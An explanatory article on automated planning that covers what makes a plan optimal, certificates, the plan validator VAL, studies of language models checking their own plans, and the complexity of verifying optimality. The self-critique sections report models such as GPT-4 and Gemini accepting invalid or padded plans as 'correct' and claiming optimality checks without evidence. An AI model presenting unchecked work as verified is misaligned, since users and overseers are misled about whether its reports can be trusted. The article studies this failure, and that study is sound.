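# Why language models cannot certify that their plans are optimal, and what breadth-first search guarantees

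## Plans, optimal plans and what it means to certify one

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a desired one. Typical problems are routing delivery trucks, running a lift or solving a sliding-tile puzzle. Specialised planning programs have existed for decades, but people now also give such problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which return plans as text. Anyone can check whether a plan works by following its steps to see if they reach the desired situation. This does not show whether a shorter or otherwise better plan exists, so a person can have the best possible plan without being able to tell that it is the best.

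### States, actions and costs

In the lecture course *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Helmert (2026) models a planning problem as a state space with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a cost for each action, a record of where each action leads from each state, an initial state and a set of goal states. In classical planning, the simplest kind, each action has exactly one outcome, only the planner's actions change anything, and the planner can observe everything.

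In *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting*, Nau writes γ(s, a) for the state that action a produces in state s, and leaves it undefined where a does not apply. A sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ then takes the start state s₀ to s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), to s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂), and so on up to sₙ. The sequence is a valid plan if each action applies in the state reached before it and sₙ is a goal state. Its cost is cost(a₁) + … + cost(aₙ). A valid plan π is optimal if cost(π) ≤ cost(π′) for every valid plan π′. Optimality, unlike validity, depends on how a plan compares with every other valid plan, and there are often infinitely many of these, since a plan can revisit the same states any number of times before it reaches the goal.

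Costs can represent money, time or anything else that adds up. Nau gives every action a cost of 1 by default, which makes an optimal plan a shortest plan.

Listing the states one by one is seldom practical, because n yes-or-no facts about the world already allow 2ⁿ states. Planning programs instead read a compact description, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which McDermott, Ghallab and colleagues (1998) defined in *PDDL* for a planning competition that year. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) explains that a PDDL problem has two parts. The domain file defines the kinds of object, the relations between them and the available actions, such as a "drive" action that moves a truck between connected cities. The task file names the particular objects, the start and the goal, such as a truck that starts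 in Paris and a package due in London. Later versions added numbers, actions with durations, and preferences (ICAPS, *PDDL papers*). An optimal plan is optimal for the description in those files. If the files omit a shortcut or give the wrong cost for an action, the plan may not be the best one in practice.

### The jug puzzle

Two unmarked jugs hold 5 litres and 3 litres. Both start empty, and the goal is to have exactly 4 litres in the larger jug. Six actions are available: fill either jug to the brim, empty either jug, or pour one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The state (x, y) means x litres in the larger jug and y in the smaller one. The start is (0, 0), and any state with x = 4 is a goal.

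One plan works from the small jug. Fill it, pour it into the large jug, fill it again, pour again, empty the large jug, pour, fill the small jug, pour. That is eight actions:

(0, 0) → (0, 3) → (3, 0) → (3, 3) → (5, 1) → (0, 1) → (1, 0) → (1, 3) → (4, 0)

Another starts with the large jug. Fill it, pour into the small jug, empty the small jug, pour the remaining 2 litres across, fill the large jug again, and top up the small one from it. That is six:

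(0, 0) → (5, 0) → (2, 3) → (2, 0) → (0, 2) → (5, 2) → (4, 3)

Both plans are valid, and with unit costs the second is better. How would one know that 6 is the minimum?

Showing that no single action can be removed from a plan does not show that the plan is optimal. Removing any one action from the six-action plan leaves the wrong amount in the large jug, but the same is true of the eight-action plan, which is not optimal. An arithmetic argument can also mislead if it overlooks another way to reach 4. Someone who notices that 3 × 3 − 5 = 4 may argue that every solution needs three fills of the small jug, one emptying of the large jug and four pours, for a total of eight actions, but 2 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 4 as well.

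Proving that the six-action plan is optimal requires showing that no shorter sequence reaches the goal. With six actions to choose from at each step, there are 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 + 7,776 = 9,330 sequences of one to five actions, and a proof has to account for all of them. Breadth-first search examines all states one action away, then all states two actions away, and so on. It covers all these sequences with very little computation and confirms that six actions is the minimum.

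An optimal plan here is one with the fewest actions. If water were scarce, we might instead want the plan that uses the least water. Suppose filling the large jug uses 5 units, filling the small one uses 3, and pouring and emptying use none. The six-action plan then uses 10 units and the eight-action plan uses 9.

### What a method can promise

In optimal planning, as Helmert defines it, the planner guarantees that the plans it returns have minimal cost. In satisficing planning, higher-cost plans are acceptable, so the planner can stop as soon as it reaches a goal. According to the TDDD48 online textbook's *Overview of Classical Planning Algorithms*, an optimal planner "must also rule out cheaper alternatives", which can take up most of the work. According to slides for a planning course at the University of Basel, many tasks that are trivial for satisficing planners are "impossibly hard"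 for optimal ones.

A guarantee is a property of a method, so one good answer does not establish it. A method is sound if it returns only valid solutions, and complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. (Helmert also requires a complete algorithm to terminate when there is no solution, and calls the weaker property semi-completeness.) An optimality guarantee is a proof that any solution the method returns has minimum cost. A sound and complete method may still lack this guarantee, as depth-first search shows.

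Depth-first search takes the first action that leads to a new state, continues from there, and backs up only when no action leads to a new state. Suppose a program runs this search on the jugs, recording the states it has visited and trying the actions in this order: fill large, fill small, empty large, empty small, pour large into small, pour small into large. It fills the large jug, fills the small one, and then empties the large one. This takes three actions to reach (0, 3), which it could have reached in one by filling the small jug at the start. The search then goes through (3, 0), (3, 3), (5, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 3) to (4, 0), where it stops with a plan of ten actions.

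The method is sound because it builds its plan only from actions that apply and tests the final state against the goal. It is also complete. The state space is finite, so the search must either reach the goal or run out of new states. If it runs out, every action from every visited state leads back to a visited state, so the goal is unreachable. Neither argument depends on the length of the plan.

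The record of visited states is essential here. Depth-first search usually keeps none, so Helmert lists it as not complete. In the jugs problem, the same program without its record would reach (0, 3), then keep refilling and emptying the large jug forever.

A planner can also guarantee optimality without being complete. For example, a program could try each action once from the start, return one that reaches the goal, and otherwise give up. With unit costs and a goal that does not already hold at the start, any plan it returns is optimal, but it returns no plan for the jug puzzle because no single action solves it.

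### Certificates

A method that has been proven correct can still give wrong answers, because the program that implements it may have bugs. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes a case from LEDA, a software library of algorithms. In 1991, LEDA added a program that tests whether a graph (a set of points with lines joining some of them) is planar, meaning that it can be drawn with no lines crossing. In 1993, a researcher sent the library's developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. The developers took some days to find the bug.

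The program already supplied a drawing when it answered "planar", so the user could check that answer, but it gave no evidence when it answered "non-planar". The developers therefore changed it to also point to a part of the graph that, by a theorem of 1930, no planar graph can contain. A user can now confirm either answer even if the program has bugs.

The drawing and the forbidden part are certificates, written objects that let an independent checker confirm a claim without trusting whoever made it. In the scheme of Alkassar and colleagues, a certifying algorithm receives a problem x and returns an answer y with a certificate w. A separate checker, usually a much simpler program, accepts x, y and w only if w proves that y is correct for x.

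Calling a solution "optimal", like calling a graph "non-planar", is a claim that something does not exist. Such claims can have surprisingly short certificates. Alkassar and colleagues imagine a dating agency that wants to arrange as many dates as possible, with no client on more than one. In their worked example the maximum is five. The certificate gives each client a number, so that every possible match either includes a client labelled 1 or joins two clients labelled 2. Only four clients are labelled 1, so at most four dates can include one of them, and clients labelled 2 can have at most one date among themselves. A reader can therefore see that no arrangement exceeds five dates without knowing how anybody found the five.

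Checkers can also contain errors. An earlier published version of the checker for this problem did not test whether any client had two dates. Alkassar and colleagues responded by proving the checker correct with the help of verification software.

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) lists three guarantees of an optimal planner: its plans are correct, no lower-cost plans exist, and the tasks it reports as unsolvable really are. A plan is its own certificate of correctness, since a checker can carry it out step by step, but it doesn't show that no lower-cost plan exists. The six jug actions, for example, don't show whether five could be enough. Certifying that they are optimal requires a separate proof of a lower bound, a number that no valid plan's cost can fall below. If the proved bound is 6 and the plan costs 6, the plan is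 optimal. The paper describes the certification of optimal plans as "still in its infancy".

### What a language model's reply establishes

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, and the system picks one, appends it and repeats. A reasoning model is trained further to write out intermediate work before it answers. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens of such work. A model may compare alternatives in this work, which may even resemble a search, but nothing about how it generates text forces it to cover every alternative.

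In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues classify asking a model for a plan as neither sound nor complete, even when the model is prompted to reason in steps first. The model can return a plan that fails or miss one that exists. Corrêa and colleagues, who found recent models competitive with the best satisficing planners, checked every plan with a validation program and discarded those it rejected. This makes the combination of model and validator sound, but a plan that passes may not be optimal. Corrêa and colleagues know of no fully generative method, one that relies on the model's text alone, that guarantees optimality.

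An optimal plan, a claim that the plan is optimal, and evidence that lets someone else confirm the claim are three different things. A model that returns the six-action jug plan without comment has given an optimal answer but has not claimed that it is optimal. A model that returns the eight-action plan and adds that no shorter solution exists has made a false claim. The same claim about the six-action plan would be true, but a reader who sees only the reply could not tell, because the sentence is the same in both cases. Evidence could be a list of every state within five actions of the start, showing that the large jug never holds 4 litres in any of them. The list would have to be complete enough for the reader to check it action by action.

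A model's output may therefore be optimal, and may even contain a proof that it is, but the fact that a model produced it doesn't prove that it is optimal. By contrast, if a correct program runs a search with an optimality guarantee, and the conditions of the guarantee hold, a theorem ensures that every plan the program returns is optimal. No such theorem covers a language model's replies. A good record on similar problems gives a reason to expect a good plan next time, which is enough for many purposes, but it is only an estimate about replies in general. If a reply contains a proof, the proof has to be checked in the same way as one from any other source.

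## Checking that a proposed plan works

The first check on a plan, whoever wrote it, is to simulate it. For each action in turn, the simulator checks the preconditions (the facts that must be true for the action to be possible) and computes the resulting state. After the last action, it tests whether the final state satisfies the goal.

In the jug puzzle, filling a jug requires that it isn't full, emptying it requires that it isn't empty, and pouring requires water in one jug and room in the other. This is the eight-action plan, simulated from (0, 0):

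| Step | Action | Precondition check | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fill small | Small holds 0 of 3 litres | (0, 3) |
| 2 | Pour small into large | Small holds 3, large has room for 5 | (3, 0) |
| 3 | Fill small | Small holds 0 of 3 litres | (3, 3) |
| 4 | Pour small into large | Small holds 3, large has room for 2 | (5, 1) |
| 5 | Empty large | Large holds 5 | (0, 1) |
| 6 | Pour small into large | Small holds 1, large has room for 5 | (1, 0) |
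| 7 | Fill small | Small holds 0 of 3 litres | (1, 3) |
| 8 | Pour small into large | Small holds 3, large has room for 4 | (4, 0) |

Every precondition holds and the large jug ends with 4 litres, so the plan is valid.

If the plan had left out step 5, the simulation would reach (5, 1) and stop at the next pour, because the large jug would have no room. If the plan had left out step 8 instead, all seven remaining actions would be possible, but the large jug would end with 1 litre. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses "executable" for plans whose actions are all possible, whether or not they reach the goal.

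Checking a plan of n actions takes n precondition checks, n state updates and one goal test, so the work grows in proportion to the plan's length. The number of states in the problem makes no difference, because the simulation visits only the states along the plan. The longest optimal plan in the benchmark of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues delivers packages in 63 actions, so checking it takes 63 steps.

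### The validator VAL

The standard program for checking plans is VAL. *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) traces it to an international planning competition whose organisers fixed the exact meaning of PDDL2.1, the version of the language used there. Once planning researchers agreed on what a valid plan was, a program could test for it. VAL is written in C++ and checks syntax, types and plan validity, according to ICAPS's *Resources* page for the competition. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes later extensions that cover more advanced features of the language.

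VAL reads the domain file, the task file and a plan. It reports whether the plan is valid and identifies the first action whose preconditions fail, if any, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains. Plans from language models need one more check, because a model may write something that isn't an action. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) first tests that every line is a well-formed action, and rejects the plan if any line is not. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) also uses VAL's verdicts as a reward signal for training models to plan.

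Checking that a plan is valid requires only the plan and the problem, so the check is the same whether the model reasoned carefully, remembered a similar problem or guessed.

VAL checks plans, so it can't check a reply that no plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable tasks among their fifty, and the four models they tested, under various prompts and agent designs, recognised them in only 32 of 360 attempts. The models called a solvable task unsolvable in one of 1,440 attempts. VAL rejects any plan a model offers for an impossible task, but the rejection doesn't show that the task is impossible.

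### What a pass establishes

If VAL passes a plan, the plan works in the formal model, and an optimal plan has at most that many actions. After the eight-action jug plan passes, we know that the optimum is at most eight actions, and after the six-action plan passes, at most six.

A plan that passes VAL may still be longer than necessary, so researchers who want to know whether a plan is optimal run a second program. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used breadth-first search to find the shortest possible length for each task. Of the valid plans that models wrote in full before acting, 83% had that length. The other 17% had also passed VAL, although shorter plans existed. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* describes a similar procedure with Fast Downward, a planner that guarantees optimal plans in the configuration used. A model's plan counts as optimal only if it passes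 VAL and is the same length as Fast Downward's plan.

Unnecessary steps can matter in practice. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compares plans written by language models with plans found by search. The gap between them was largest on tasks where some actions depend on the state left by earlier ones. Only 17% of the models' turns on those tasks ended in an invalid plan, and much of the gap came from plans that passed validation but had extra or misordered steps.

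### GPT-4 as its own checker

VAL needs a PDDL description, and most people who ask a chatbot for a plan don't have one. They could instead ask the model to check its own plan. Checking a plan takes much less computation than finding one, so a model might be better at checking plans than at making them.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested this idea with GPT-4, then a leading model. They used problems whose answers a program could check:

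- In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a graph with a limited number of colours so that no two joined points match.
- In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, it must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the meaningful names replaced, so that an action might be called "succumb".

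GPT-4 proposed an answer and was then asked, in a separate prompt, to verify it. If GPT-4 found a fault, its criticism went into the next request, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, a second arrangement replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a sound verifier, a program that accepts only correct answers. For the planning problems, this was VAL. In a third arrangement, called sampling, GPT-4 received the original question repeatedly, with no feedback, until the sound verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved in each domain.

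| Domain | Single answer | Self-critique | Sound verifier, reporting the first error | Sampling, 15 attempts | Sampling, 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique made the results worse in every domain except Blocksworld. To see why, Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 a mixture of correct and incorrect answers to judge. A false positive is a wrong answer GPT-4 accepted, and a false negative is a correct answer it rejected.

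| Domain | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) |

When GPT-4 checked its own answers in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected nearly all of them, whether or not they were correct. It tried again after each rejection, so it discarded correct answers and often finished with incorrect ones.

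In Blocksworld the more serious problem was accepting plans that couldn't work. GPT-4 accepted 30 of 100 plans that contained an impossible action, but only 2 of 100 that were possible throughout and missed the goal. It also accepted 15 of the 40 impossible plans that it had written itself. When it did reject an impossible plan, it rarely gave the right reason. (This breakdown adds up to 49 false positives, not the 64 in the paper's summary, so the exact rate is uncertain.)

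Repeated sampling kept most of the gain from a sound verifier. With 25 attempts, it did better than detailed feedback in every domain except Blocksworld, where feedback on the first error was still clearly better. Some of the gain comes simply from having more chances to succeed. If GPT-4 had a 5% chance of success on every attempt at the Game of 24, it would solve 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, of the problems within 15 attempts. It actually solved 28%, presumably because the problems differ in difficulty and repeated attempts rarely help with one it almost never gets right.

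Repeated attempts help little without a way to recognise a correct answer. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers instead of using a verifier, GPT-4 solved 6% of the Game of 24 problems and 42% of the Blocksworld problems, hardly more than with a single answer.

### Self-critique that follows the plan step by step

Later work at Google DeepMind found that self-critique could help a great deal. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write plans, criticise them and try again, for up to ten rounds of correction, and used VAL only to score the final plan. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, the share of valid plans rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict. With VAL as the critic, the share reached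 91.5%. On a set of delivery problems, self-critique raised the share from 60.7% to 93.2%, compared with 95.0% with VAL as the critic. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved by more than 20 percentage points on Blocksworld.

The critic's instructions explain much of this. They included the PDDL domain file and directions to take each action in turn, look up and check its preconditions, and write out the resulting state, as in the jug table above. Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the instructions one after another and measured the results on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. With the full instructions, ten rounds of correction raised the share of valid plans from 55.7% to 79.5%. The final share was 74.4% without the domain file and 64.0% without the step-by-step procedure as well. When they also dropped the instruction to verify each action, it was 57.5%, barely better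 than with no critique.

They also reran prompts from the earlier study on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the problems in English and no request to reason step by step, self-critique raised the result only from 18.5% to 19.2%, so a newer model wasn't enough by itself. With step-by-step reasoning, self-critique raised it from 20.3% to 29.7%, and with both step-by-step reasoning and problems in PDDL, from 39.2% to 65.0%.

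The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-4 had also gained from self-critique in Blocksworld, and Bohnet and colleagues did not test the Game of 24 or graph colouring. But when Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 check Blocksworld plans step by step, false positives fell from 64 to 26, false negatives rose from 24 to 37, and the full loop solved 53% of the problems instead of 55%.

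Even the improved critic fell short of VAL on harder problems. With up to seven blocks, self-critique reached 79.5% on the test problems, compared with 92.7% for VAL's feedback. Most of the critic's remaining errors were false positives, which are more dangerous for users because the model presents a failing plan as one it has checked.

### Newer models as checkers

Models have since become much better at judging plans. In *ACPBench* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions about planning, GPT-4o scored 52.5% on plan validation, its worst task. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether plans were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, even at a low reasoning setting. About 1 in 300 of the plans GPT-5 accepted was invalid.

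The results were slightly worse when Ramani and colleagues also had GPT-5 translate each problem and plan into the input language of a model checker, a program that tests whether a formally described system has a given property. Accuracy was 95.9%, excluding the 6.9% of cases in which the checker could not process the translation. A sound checker's result is reliable only for the description it receives. If a language model writes that description, someone still has to confirm that it matches the problem.

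Training can improve self-checking. Outside planning, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at verifying their own solutions after being trained to do so.

But adding a critic does not always help. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested agents that carried out their plans one action at a time, using four older models without special training in reasoning. In one version, a second call to the same model reviewed each action before the agent took it. Impossible actions still ended 66% of the attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the critic. The critic had only the history the agent already had and could not look up the current state. The researchers recommend using a sound validator to catch impossible actions before the agent takes them.

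### Why a better validity check doesn't establish optimality

A model that checked plans as reliably as VAL would still correctly accept the eight-action jug plan every time.

A transcript from Bohnet and colleagues shows this. At the start, block 5 is on block 2, which is on block 1, which is on block 4. Block 3 is on the table. The goal is to have block 3 on block 2, block 2 on block 5, and block 1 on block 4. The model's plan puts block 5 on the table, block 2 on block 5, and block 3 on block 2, which takes six actions and achieves the goal. It then lifts block 1 off block 4 and puts it back. The model checked all eight actions and concluded that "the plan is correct". The plan is valid, but the last two actions are unnecessary.

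Six actions is the minimum here, because blocks 5, 2 and 3 all have to move and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to release it. The critic's instructions did not require an argument of this kind. The model's record of the states also contains mistakes. After the sixth action, it omits that block 2 is on block 5, and it lists block 3 as both clear and not clear. The verdict was still right, but the record does not prove even that the plan is valid.

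Models may be good at following one plan but much weaker at reasoning about everything that could happen. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Qwen3.5-27B found the first invalid step of a plan in 93.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering. In the same setting, it scored 56.9% on questions about which facts could ever become true and 6.9% on questions about which actions could ever become possible. Larger models were better at following individual actions, but hardly better at reasoning about the whole set of reachable states. The study did not include the strongest proprietary models, which may do better.

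Proving that a plan is optimal is one of the harder questions, and asking a model to check does not by itself prove it. A summary of Gemini's reasoning in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) includes the line "Let's double check to make sure the plan is optimized", which mentions a check but gives no evidence.

Asking the model for a better plan can still be useful. If it finds one, VAL can confirm that the new plan works, which proves that the original was not optimal. A better plan may still exist if the model finds none, and ruling that out is generally as hard as finding an optimal plan.

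## Why checking that a plan is optimal is as hard as finding an optimal one

Finding one better plan is enough to refute a claim of optimality, but confirming the claim requires ruling out every better plan. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, shows that starting with a plan to check helps very little in the worst case. Anyone with a fast general method for checking optimality could turn it into one for finding optimal plans, as long as those plans are short enough to write out.

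### Four classes of problem

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, such as "does this task have a plan of at most five actions?", and how the work needed to answer them grows with the length of the input, n. Work is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential work, such as 2ⁿ, soon becomes unmanageable as n increases. At n = 60, n² is 3,600, while 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion.

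Four classes matter here. The definitions of P, NP and PSPACE follow Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*.

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. "Is this plan valid?" is one of them.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. If a task has a plan of at most five actions, the plan itself is the evidence.
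- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such evidence. "Is this plan the shortest?" is one of them, because a shorter plan proves that the answer is no.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, and all three lie inside PSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

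Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, but the question has been open since 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Researchers had regarded that problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Days later, Basu and Sabin (2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*) reported rumors of unpublished AI discoveries, but P versus NP has no public solution. Most of the results below therefore carry the condition "unless P = NP".

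### Turning a checker into a planner

Checking that a plan is optimal is never much harder than finding an optimal plan, because anyone who can find one can compare its cost with that of the plan being checked.

For the other direction, suppose we have a checker, a program that takes a task and a valid plan and correctly reports whether the plan is optimal, but never supplies a better one. We can use it to find out whether a task has a plan of at most k actions. We add k + 1 dummy actions to the task, which work only in a fixed order. Each dummy action only makes the next one possible, except the last, which achieves the goal directly. We then use the checker to test whether this chain of dummy actions is an optimal plan.

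For the jugs with k = 5, the new task has six extra actions, step 1 to step 6, and step 6 puts exactly 4 litres in the large jug. The plan "step 1, step 2, …, step 6" is valid, but it is optimal only if no shorter plan exists.

- A plan that uses step 6 must also use the five steps before it, so it has at least six actions.
- A plan that doesn't use step 6 gains nothing from the other dummy steps. Without them, it is an ordinary plan for the jugs.

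A plan shorter than the chain therefore exists exactly when the jug problem can be solved in five actions or fewer. It can't, so the checker reports that the chain is optimal, which proves that the real six-action plan is optimal too.

We can also use the checker to find an optimal plan by calling it repeatedly. First we find the plan's length by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For the jugs, the checker accepts the chain for k = 1 to 5 and rejects it for k = 6, so the shortest plan has six actions. To find the first action, we try each of the six possible actions and ask whether the goal is within five actions of the resulting state. We keep an action that passes this test and repeat the process from the new state, with one fewer action left each time. This takes at most 6 + 6 × 6 = 42 calls. In general, the number of calls grows with the length of the shortest plan multiplied by the number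 of actions available. With a polynomial-time checker, we could therefore find optimal plans of polynomial length in polynomial time.

Bäckström and Jonsson show that "does this task have a plan of at most k actions?" is NP-complete when the input gives k in unary, where five is written 11111. The same construction then takes polynomial time, because the chain it writes out has only k + 1 actions, so "is this plan non-optimal?" is NP-hard. That question is also in NP, because a validator can quickly check a shorter plan as evidence. "Is this plan optimal?" is therefore coNP-complete, and a polynomial-time checker would prove that P = NP.

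Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024) state this result for classical planning in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification*. They remark that the problem itself had received little attention, although researchers had studied many related ones. Their argument relies on the fact that only the length of the proposed plan matters. A plan of length L is optimal exactly when the task has no plan of length L − 1 or less, whatever the L actions are. Having a plan therefore helps little, as with the dummy chain, which is a valid plan but contains no information about the jugs.

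Checking that a plan is nearly optimal is no easier in the worst case. Lin and colleagues find that deciding whether a plan's length is within a given distance of the optimum is also coNP-complete. For example, to confirm that the eight-action jug plan is at most two actions too long, we have to show that no plan has five or fewer actions, which is also what we have to show to prove that the six-action plan is optimal.

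### An earlier result about tours

A similar result holds for routes. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits each of a set of cities once and returns to the start, given the distances between them. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that deciding whether a given tour is longer than necessary is NP-complete.

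They began with another NP-complete problem: deciding whether a network of points, some of them joined by lines, has a route that follows the lines, visits every point once and returns to its start. They showed that the problem remains NP-complete even if the input includes a route that visits every point once but can't be closed, because no line joins its last point to its first. In their construction, such a route always exists, so being given one provides no information about whether a closed route exists. The given route has the same role as the dummy chain.

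To turn this into a question about tours, they set the distance between two points to 1 if a line joins them and 2 if not. With ten points, the given route uses nine lines and no line joins its two ends, so closing it into a tour gives a length of 9 + 2 = 11. A shorter tour would have length 10 and use only lines, so it would be a closed route through all ten points. Anyone who could tell whether the tour of length 11 is optimal could therefore tell whether the network has a closed route.

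Changing the distances extends the result to nearly optimal tours. Suppose we only want to know whether a tour is at most twice as long as the shortest. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz make the missing links longer, giving each a distance of 12 in the ten-point case. The given tour then has length 21. If a closed route exists, the optimum is 10 and the tour is more than twice as long. If none exists, every tour needs at least one missing link, so 21 is the optimum. The same method works for any fixed percentage above the optimum.

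These distances are artificial, since two short hops can replace a direct link of length 12. On an ordinary map, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. When that holds, according to the paper, polynomial-time algorithms can produce tours that are guaranteed to be at most 50% longer than the shortest. Whether near-optimality can be guaranteed in polynomial time may therefore depend on the kind of input.

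The paper mainly studied local search, which starts with some tour and keeps replacing it with a better one until it finds no improvement. If local search is to stop only at optimal tours, its last round has to confirm that no better tour exists. Unless P = NP, a round of such a search takes more than polynomial time on some inputs. If every round takes polynomial time, there is no guarantee of how close the final tour is to optimal when distances are arbitrary.

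### When the better plan may be too long to write out

So far, the proposed plan has been written out in full and every action has cost 1. Any better plan is then shorter than the proposed one, so a validator can check that better plan quickly. Without these two conditions, checking optimality can become harder.

In the Tower of Hanoi, moving n discs from one peg to another, one at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For 30 discs, that is 1,073,741,823 moves, so the plan would fill a billion lines even though its length can be written in ten digits. If someone gives only a number of this size and claims that it is the optimal length, a shorter plan would disprove the claim, but that plan might still have hundreds of millions of actions, too many to check quickly.

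Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed a simple planning language in which each action lists the facts it requires and the facts it makes true or false. He showed that deciding whether a task has a plan of at most k actions is PSPACE-complete when the input gives k in ordinary notation. Deciding whether the task has any plan is also PSPACE-complete.

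A computer can answer both questions with little memory. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. To decide whether state A can lead to state B within N actions, the program tries every state M as a halfway point. For each M, it uses the same method to decide whether A can lead to M and M can lead to B, each within N/2 actions. A limit of about a billion actions takes 30 levels of halving, so the program stores only about 30 halfway points at a time. The running time is enormous, but PSPACE limits only memory.

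Bylander showed that planning is also PSPACE-hard by translating computations into planning tasks. The facts represent the contents of a computer's memory, and each action carries out part of one step of its program, so a plan exists exactly when the program accepts its input. Planning is PSPACE-hard even when actions are limited to two preconditions and two effects. With one precondition and one effect, it is still NP-hard, but whether it belongs to NP remains open, according to Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*.

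The table shows how the results collected by Lin and colleagues depend on what the input contains. These results apply to classical planning with unit costs, where the input lists every action separately.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is this written plan valid? | In P |
| Does a plan of at most k actions exist, with k in unary? | NP-complete |
| Is this written plan the shortest? | coNP-complete |
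| Is this written plan within a given distance of the shortest? | coNP-complete |
| Does a plan of at most k actions exist, with k in ordinary notation? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is this number, given without a plan, the length of the shortest plan? | PSPACE-complete |

PDDL files usually describe actions by templates, such as "drive any truck between any two connected cities". Checking that a written plan is optimal remains coNP-complete with templates. Checking a claimed optimal length without a plan becomes even harder, because a short template can stand for an enormous number of actions.

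Action costs can have a similar effect even when the plan is written out. A better plan is always shorter when every action has unit cost, but it may be longer under other costs. For example, the eight-action jug plan uses less water than the six-action one. If a task contains zero-cost actions, a better plan could be exponentially longer than the original.

In *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*, Aghighi and Bäckström set every cost to zero, so asking whether a plan of cost 0 exists is the same as asking whether any plan exists. To adapt this to checking, we take any task, make all its actions free, and add one action of cost 1 that achieves the goal immediately. The plan with only that action is optimal exactly when the original task has no plan. Checking whether even a one-action plan is optimal is therefore PSPACE-complete if the task may contain free actions.

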